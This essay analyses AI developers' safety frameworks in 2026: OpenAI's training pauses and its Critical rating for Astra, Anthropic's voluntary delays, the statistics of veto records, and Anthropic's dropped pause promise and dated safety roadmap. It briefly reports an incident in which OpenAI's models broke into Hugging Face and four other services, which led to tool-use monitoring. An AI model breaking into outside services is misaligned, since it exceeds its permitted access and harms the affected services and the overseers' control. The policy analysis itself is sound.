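When critics objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and later to the missing risk tiers, OpenAI relied on its own reading of its documents and kept the models on the market. In August 2026 it slowed down, at considerable cost. OpenAI's statements help distinguish some of the reasons it responded differently.

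| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold |
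| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

The measures specific to Astra are the most likely to have resulted from the framework. In its August statement, OpenAI wrote that once it had determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical threshold, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools and applied its strictest security to work involving Astra. OpenAI presented both steps as a consequence of that finding.

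The two-week pause is harder to credit to the framework. The August statement gives both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also linked the pause to the incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI did not say which day the pause began. If it began in July, the Astra finding on 7 August cannot have caused it.

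OpenAI also tightened its procedures for models that had not reached Critical. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. It acknowledged needing an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." This suggests the incident revealed dangers in training that the framework had not covered well.

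OpenAI had already restarted its large training run by the time it announced the Critical rating, which is supposed to trigger a halt to further development. The formal rating therefore seems to have stopped little beyond what the incident and the preliminary finding had already stopped.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had put the new requirements in place before restarting, which is the purpose of a halt. But *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards for one model and does not set a standard that the next Critical model would have to meet. OpenAI (2026) then released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, in September.

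The framework probably caused some of the restrictions on Astra, and it gave OpenAI a reason to warn the public early. But most of the pause in training looks like a response to the Hugging Face incident. The evidence of the framework's influence would be stronger if OpenAI had paused after a bad test result with no incident a few weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

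Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the delay. Its remaining commitment to delay applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. They were releasing models of similar strength in 2026, so it almost certainly didn't apply. Anthropic appears to have used the freedom to pause voluntarily that it had spelled out in April.

Under the first section's working definition, a voluntary delay counts toward a procedure's effect only if an adverse finding led to it. The delay may still have made the next model safer. But executives can end a delay they chose freely whenever they want, and they could have done so in response to a competitor's release in December without breaching the policy.

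Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This is closer to how a safety procedure should work, since the company identified a weak safeguard and held back models because of it. To credit the policy for the pause, one would need to know whether the judgement came from a Risk Report or Amodei and his colleagues reached it another way.

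### What a record without vetoes can prove

Neither company has published a full list of its adverse findings and what followed each one. Even if one did, readers could easily conclude too much from it.

Suppose a developer's safety committee has made 12 adverse findings, and none of them blocked a release. One might conclude that the committee has no power. But if each adverse finding has the same chance of blocking a release, and the cases are independent, then:

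*P(no vetoes in n findings) = (1 − veto rate)ⁿ*

With a veto rate of 22%, the chance of seeing no vetoes in 12 findings is 0.78^12, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record is therefore compatible with any veto rate from zero to 22%, so the committee might be a ceremony or might block more than one release in five.

| Adverse findings with no veto | Highest veto rate still compatible with the record |
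|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The record does rule out a committee that blocks half of the models it objects to, because the chance of it failing to block 12 in a row would be about 1 in 4,000. But a developer that releases a few major models a year would need many years to build up 59 adverse findings, and its staff, leaders and framework would all have changed by then. The 12 cases may also not be independent. If the same chief executive made every decision under the same commercial pressure, they provide less information than 12 independent decisions would, and the range should be wider.

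The same reasoning applies to favorable cases. If we treat the Astra finding as one adverse finding that led to a change of course, the true share of adverse findings that lead to such a change could still be as low as 5%.

The committee may also have had a large effect without vetoing any release. In some of the 12 cases, the engineers may have fixed the model after the committee objected, which would have removed its reason to block the release. A useful record would therefore list repairs, delays and restrictions as well as cancelled releases.

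Public records may also omit some adverse findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses in agreements between developers and outside evaluators. An exit clause may persuade a company to accept a review, but it lets the company withhold an adverse finding, so the public learns only that the review took place. If ten reviews produced three adverse findings and the company used the clause each time, the public record would contain seven favorable reports and three reviews with no published findings, which would be the first to ask about when counting adverse findings.

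## Is it worth publishing commitments that a company may not keep?

A developer can avoid breaking promises by making very few. Legal risk gives companies a reason to do that, and by Zhu's count, developers who change an existing commitment usually weaken it. Some scholars of corporate social responsibility (CSR) would regret this trend because they think a company that announces a goal it can't yet meet may end up behaving better than one that announces nothing.

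Aspirational talk means public commitments that go beyond current practice and may help to change it. In *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, Penttilä applies the term to goals and ideals that an organization "cannot yet live up to." An AI developer's plan to protect its models against the world's best hackers would qualify.

### How talk might change practice

The best-known defense of aspirational talk comes from Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*. They start from the idea that communication can change the world as well as describe it, as when somebody makes a promise and so takes on an obligation. They also build on Brunsson's work on hypocrisy. Brunsson thought that talk could help an organization cope with conflicting demands, while Christensen and colleagues argue that it can also improve what the organization does. Their argument has four steps:

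1. A company announces a standard that is higher than its present conduct.
2. The announcement raises the expectations of staff, customers and critics.
3. These people notice the gap and press the company to close it.
4. The company's practice moves towards the standard, even if it never gets there.

If critics treat every gap between a company's commitments and its conduct as a scandal, managers will learn to announce only what they have already achieved, leaving no ambitious standard to hold them to. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019) warned that all sorts of inconsistencies, in unofficial talk as well as official statements, now attract accusations of hypocrisy.

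Critics are still necessary, because a company feels no pressure to keep its commitments if everyone excuses it in advance for breaking them. The argument for publishing commitments supports judging a company by whether the gap between its commitments and its practice is closing.

There is some evidence that public commitments can lead companies to act. Lisa Koep interviewed corporate social responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and found that public statements triggered action inside their companies. One executive called them a "commitment device," according to a summary by Emerald Publishing. But the interviewees were describing the value of their own work, so their opinions are weaker evidence than their companies' conduct would be.

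### Hiring goals that employers missed

In *What Promises Are Worth* (1985), the economist Jonathan Leonard compared the hiring goals in federal contractors' affirmative action plans with their actual employment in later years. The goals were inflated, and employers did not treat them as quotas. But workplaces that promised to employ more women and minorities did go on to employ more. In a wider review, *The Effectiveness of Equal Employment Law and Affirmative Action Regulation*, Leonard called the goals "greatly inflated" but "not hollow promises."

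An employer that already planned to hire more women might have set a higher goal, in which case the goal would predict the hiring without causing it. Leonard still concluded that the system of goals had prompted increases, but these were at workplaces the government had reviewed. He doubted that the detailed enforcement tools did much, but he judged the review process effective as a whole. His findings are therefore much stronger evidence for ambitious goals combined with an outside check than for goals alone.

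A hiring goal also differs from a promise to pause because it can be partly met, and critics can see any shortfall every year. An employer that promises to hire 20 women and hires 8 has still hired 8. If a developer promises to pause when its models become too dangerous, critics can see no shortfall until that happens. The developer must then keep the whole promise at once, with competitors close behind. Leonard's finding therefore applies better to goals that a developer can partly meet, such as fixing a list of security weaknesses.

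### Starting lenient and tightening later

A policy that a company adopts purely for show might still be useful if the company can be made to follow it later. Some researchers believe that transparency forces companies to carry out their policies, while others believe that companies are more likely to eventually do so if nobody watches too closely at first. Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn (2021), in *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility*, built a formal model to examine when each view is right.

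Whether such commitments are worth publishing may depend on when scrutiny begins. A policy that is lenient at first attracts companies that would have refused a strict one, and scrutiny comes afterwards. According to the University of Lausanne, this sequence may produce the most genuine adoption, even when many companies have little intention of meaningfully following the policy.

A simplified example, which is not the researchers' own model, shows the logic. Suppose 20 of 100 companies would follow a safety practice seriously whatever happened, and the other 80 would adopt it only if they could fake it. With checks from the start, only the 20 adopt it. Without checks, all 100 do, and over a few years 20 of the fakers become serious, perhaps because they hired staff who believe in the practice, as the government agency Tilcsik studied did. This brings the number of serious companies to 40.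 If inspections then begin and half of the remaining 60 fakers comply, the total rises to 70.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Strict rules would have kept many companies out. If most of the 80 would have complied with strict rules anyway, the lenient years gained nothing.
- Joining changes companies or makes it embarrassing to leave. Otherwise the fakers will quit when the inspectors arrive.
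- The inspectors do arrive. If they never come, 60 companies go on faking.

AI developers fit the first half of this pattern fairly well. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, and the looseness of the early ones probably made that easier. Laws now prevent large developers from abandoning their frameworks, but developers can still avoid stricter commitments by rewriting them.

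The lenient years also allow some harm. A few more years of poor recycling may be acceptable if it gets more companies to recycle properly in the end. It would be much harder to accept a few years of weak safeguards on models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### How aspirational talk fails

Talk can replace action. Brunsson's city council announced a greener future but still built the road, and the American companies that adopted executive pay plans on paper became less likely to make real reforms. Staff may also disengage, according to the conceptual article *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020). It argues that when managers start to talk about responsibility, employees pay attention and examine what the company does, but tensions build if managers keep repeating the same message to persuade themselves. The article recommends "agonistic" talk instead,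 which leaves room for open disagreement.

Staff silence about missed commitments would be a serious problem for an AI developer, because its staff are best placed to hold it to its goals. For example, an engineer who has seen the company miss three security deadlines may not speak up when it misses a fourth.

Outsiders may also become less vigilant because they believe the promise. Suppose a company would hold back 20% of its dangerous models without a public promise and 40% with one. A government's own check stops half of the dangerous models the company tries to release.

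| | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|
| No promise, government check | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% |
| Promise, government check | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Promise, government drops its check | 0.6 × 1 = 60% |

The promise improves the company's behavior by the same amount whether or not the government treats it as a guarantee, but it makes the world more dangerous if the government does.

A company can also lower a target shortly before it has to meet it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had promised to have ready for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Shortly before that, in the same month, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic published a marked-up copy and called the change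 a minor revision, and it may have been a sensible correction.

Anthropic had done something similar in October 2024, when it admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. It said the extra time would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. Critics can learn from an admission like this, but they can no longer hold the company to the old deadline.

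### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the most important test of these ideas at an AI developer. The new version drops the promise to pause and separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals.

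Anthropic said the old policy had worked in some ways, pushing the company to develop better filters against dangerous requests about weapons and encouraging competitors and legislators to adopt similar frameworks. Christensen and colleagues would expect these effects, but Anthropic is judging its own policy, and nobody knows what it would have built without one.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the result would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but its test results fell in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

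Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to meet them, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued more broadly against rigid promises. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly set a goal, so anyone who got in the way met resistance. That kind of pressure doesn't require a threat to stop training. He also thinks a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a runner who goes faster by chasing a personal record than a world record.

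Karnofsky also worried about honesty. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he expected its reports to be more candid once a bad result had less drastic consequences.

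Whether more candid reporting makes anyone safer depends on how often the company acts on the reports. Suppose that under a strict policy, staff report only 30% of dangerous models, but the company pauses every model they report. Under a softer policy, staff report 80%. The company then pauses 40% of dangerous models if it acts on half of the reports, but only 20% if it acts on a quarter. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to expect more adverse findings under a softer policy, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will respond to enough of them.

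His last reason, which Anthropic also gives, was competition. He doubted that any leading developer would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy. He accepted that it could be right for one developer to pause alone in some future situation, but didn't think anyone could define that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause.

### What critics say the promise was worth

Several critics agree that Anthropic was right to drop the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break its word. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. But the critics object that people had relied on the promise, and they think Anthropic should face consequences for breaking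 it.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear." Hubinger has since said he meant that the text was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The policy also had an escape clause, which GovAI traces through the versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The written promise was therefore conditional, but Anthropic did little to correct people who thought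 it was firm.

According to Mowshowitz, the misunderstanding mattered because many people who feared advanced AI saw the policy as a compromise, in which they accepted continued development and Anthropic would stop if it became too dangerous. If he is right, the promise helped Anthropic gain acceptance for years, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had to act on it. This is the clearest sign that an audience may have relaxed, though nobody has measured how many people would have opposed Anthropic otherwise.

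Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026, and that the new policy's transparency commitments still carry some weight. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also defended the rewrite in October as necessary for flexibility and pointed to other choices that had been commercially costly, such as strict filters on biology questions.

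By November the criticism had spread well beyond AI safety circles. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." "Quietly" is an unfair description of the main change in February, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It better describes some smaller changes that Zhu found missing from the company's own summaries.

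GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last. But they also pointed out that Anthropic could have made other firm promises at fairly low cost, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. This is a good answer to Karnofsky, because a company can promise a safety budget without foreseeing the future.

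Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time and gave up something important to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused releases in November. Anthropic also delayed training, and it had promised neither step, which counts somewhat in its favor. But competitors and governments can't plan around a voluntary pause. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

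### When an ambitious goal deserves the benefit of the doubt

The arguments on both sides suggest that publishing commitments a company may not keep is defensible if the company does three things. It should mark how firm each commitment is, because outsiders may otherwise drop their own precautions. It should report when it misses one, so that staff and critics can see the gap between what the company promised and what it does, and press the company to close it. It should also list every change it makes to the commitments, because otherwise it can close that gap by quietly lowering the goal.

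Anthropic now does better on the first condition than it did before 2026. It separates its own plans from its advice to the industry, and it often says how likely it is to meet a goal. For example, it was "highly confident" of finishing a report on how long to keep customers' data, but had only "moderate confidence" of building an automated system to attack its own safeguards. The word "commitment" is still confusing. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic distinguishes its goals from its commitments, although it can revise both. Anthropic could help by stating next to each commitment who can change it and how much notice they must give.

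The roadmap's record on the other conditions is fairly good. The table uses the update log that Anthropic (2026) publishes with the roadmap, and takes the original wording and dates from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
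| First phase of a test version of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September; it later said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, but had not focused on physical security |
| Automated attacks that match the best outside hackers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026; the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons |
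| Systematic checks that Claude models follow their constitution, a document describing how they should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October; Anthropic had done much of it, but had tested its own safety arguments less than it intended |

The automated attack goal is a good example of a useful aspiration because Anthropic set a test it could fail, admitted that it might, and published the result. But the company judged the result itself, so an outside group should repeat the comparison.

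The secure research environment is harder to assess. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it, explaining that it needed the staff for a broader security upgrade. That may have been the right decision, but a reader who saw only the current roadmap in September would have seen a goal that was on time, when it was four months past its original deadline.

A company could fix this by scoring each goal against its original wording and date, even after replacing it. The archive has the information needed to do this, but readers have to do it themselves. Anthropic also describes the constitution goal as "retired," which is generous because it partly missed that goal. It stopped one of the promised checks, on samples of training data, because the check had found nothing that other reviews had missed. An outside evaluator with access to those reviews could judge whether that was a good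 reason.

The list of changes is more complete for the roadmap than for the policy, because the redline for the policy's February rewrite is missing. It should be more complete for the policy, which contains the commitments that outsiders are most likely to rely on.

Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to all its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the people best able to press for progress can see the full goals. Karnofsky admits it is an open question whether these goals will motivate the company as strongly as the old threat of a pause. Two of the goals are due on 1 January 2027: a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help, and central records of all critical AI development at the company. If Anthropic is going to miss either goal, its staff probably know by now, and the company could say so before the deadline without changing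 the date.
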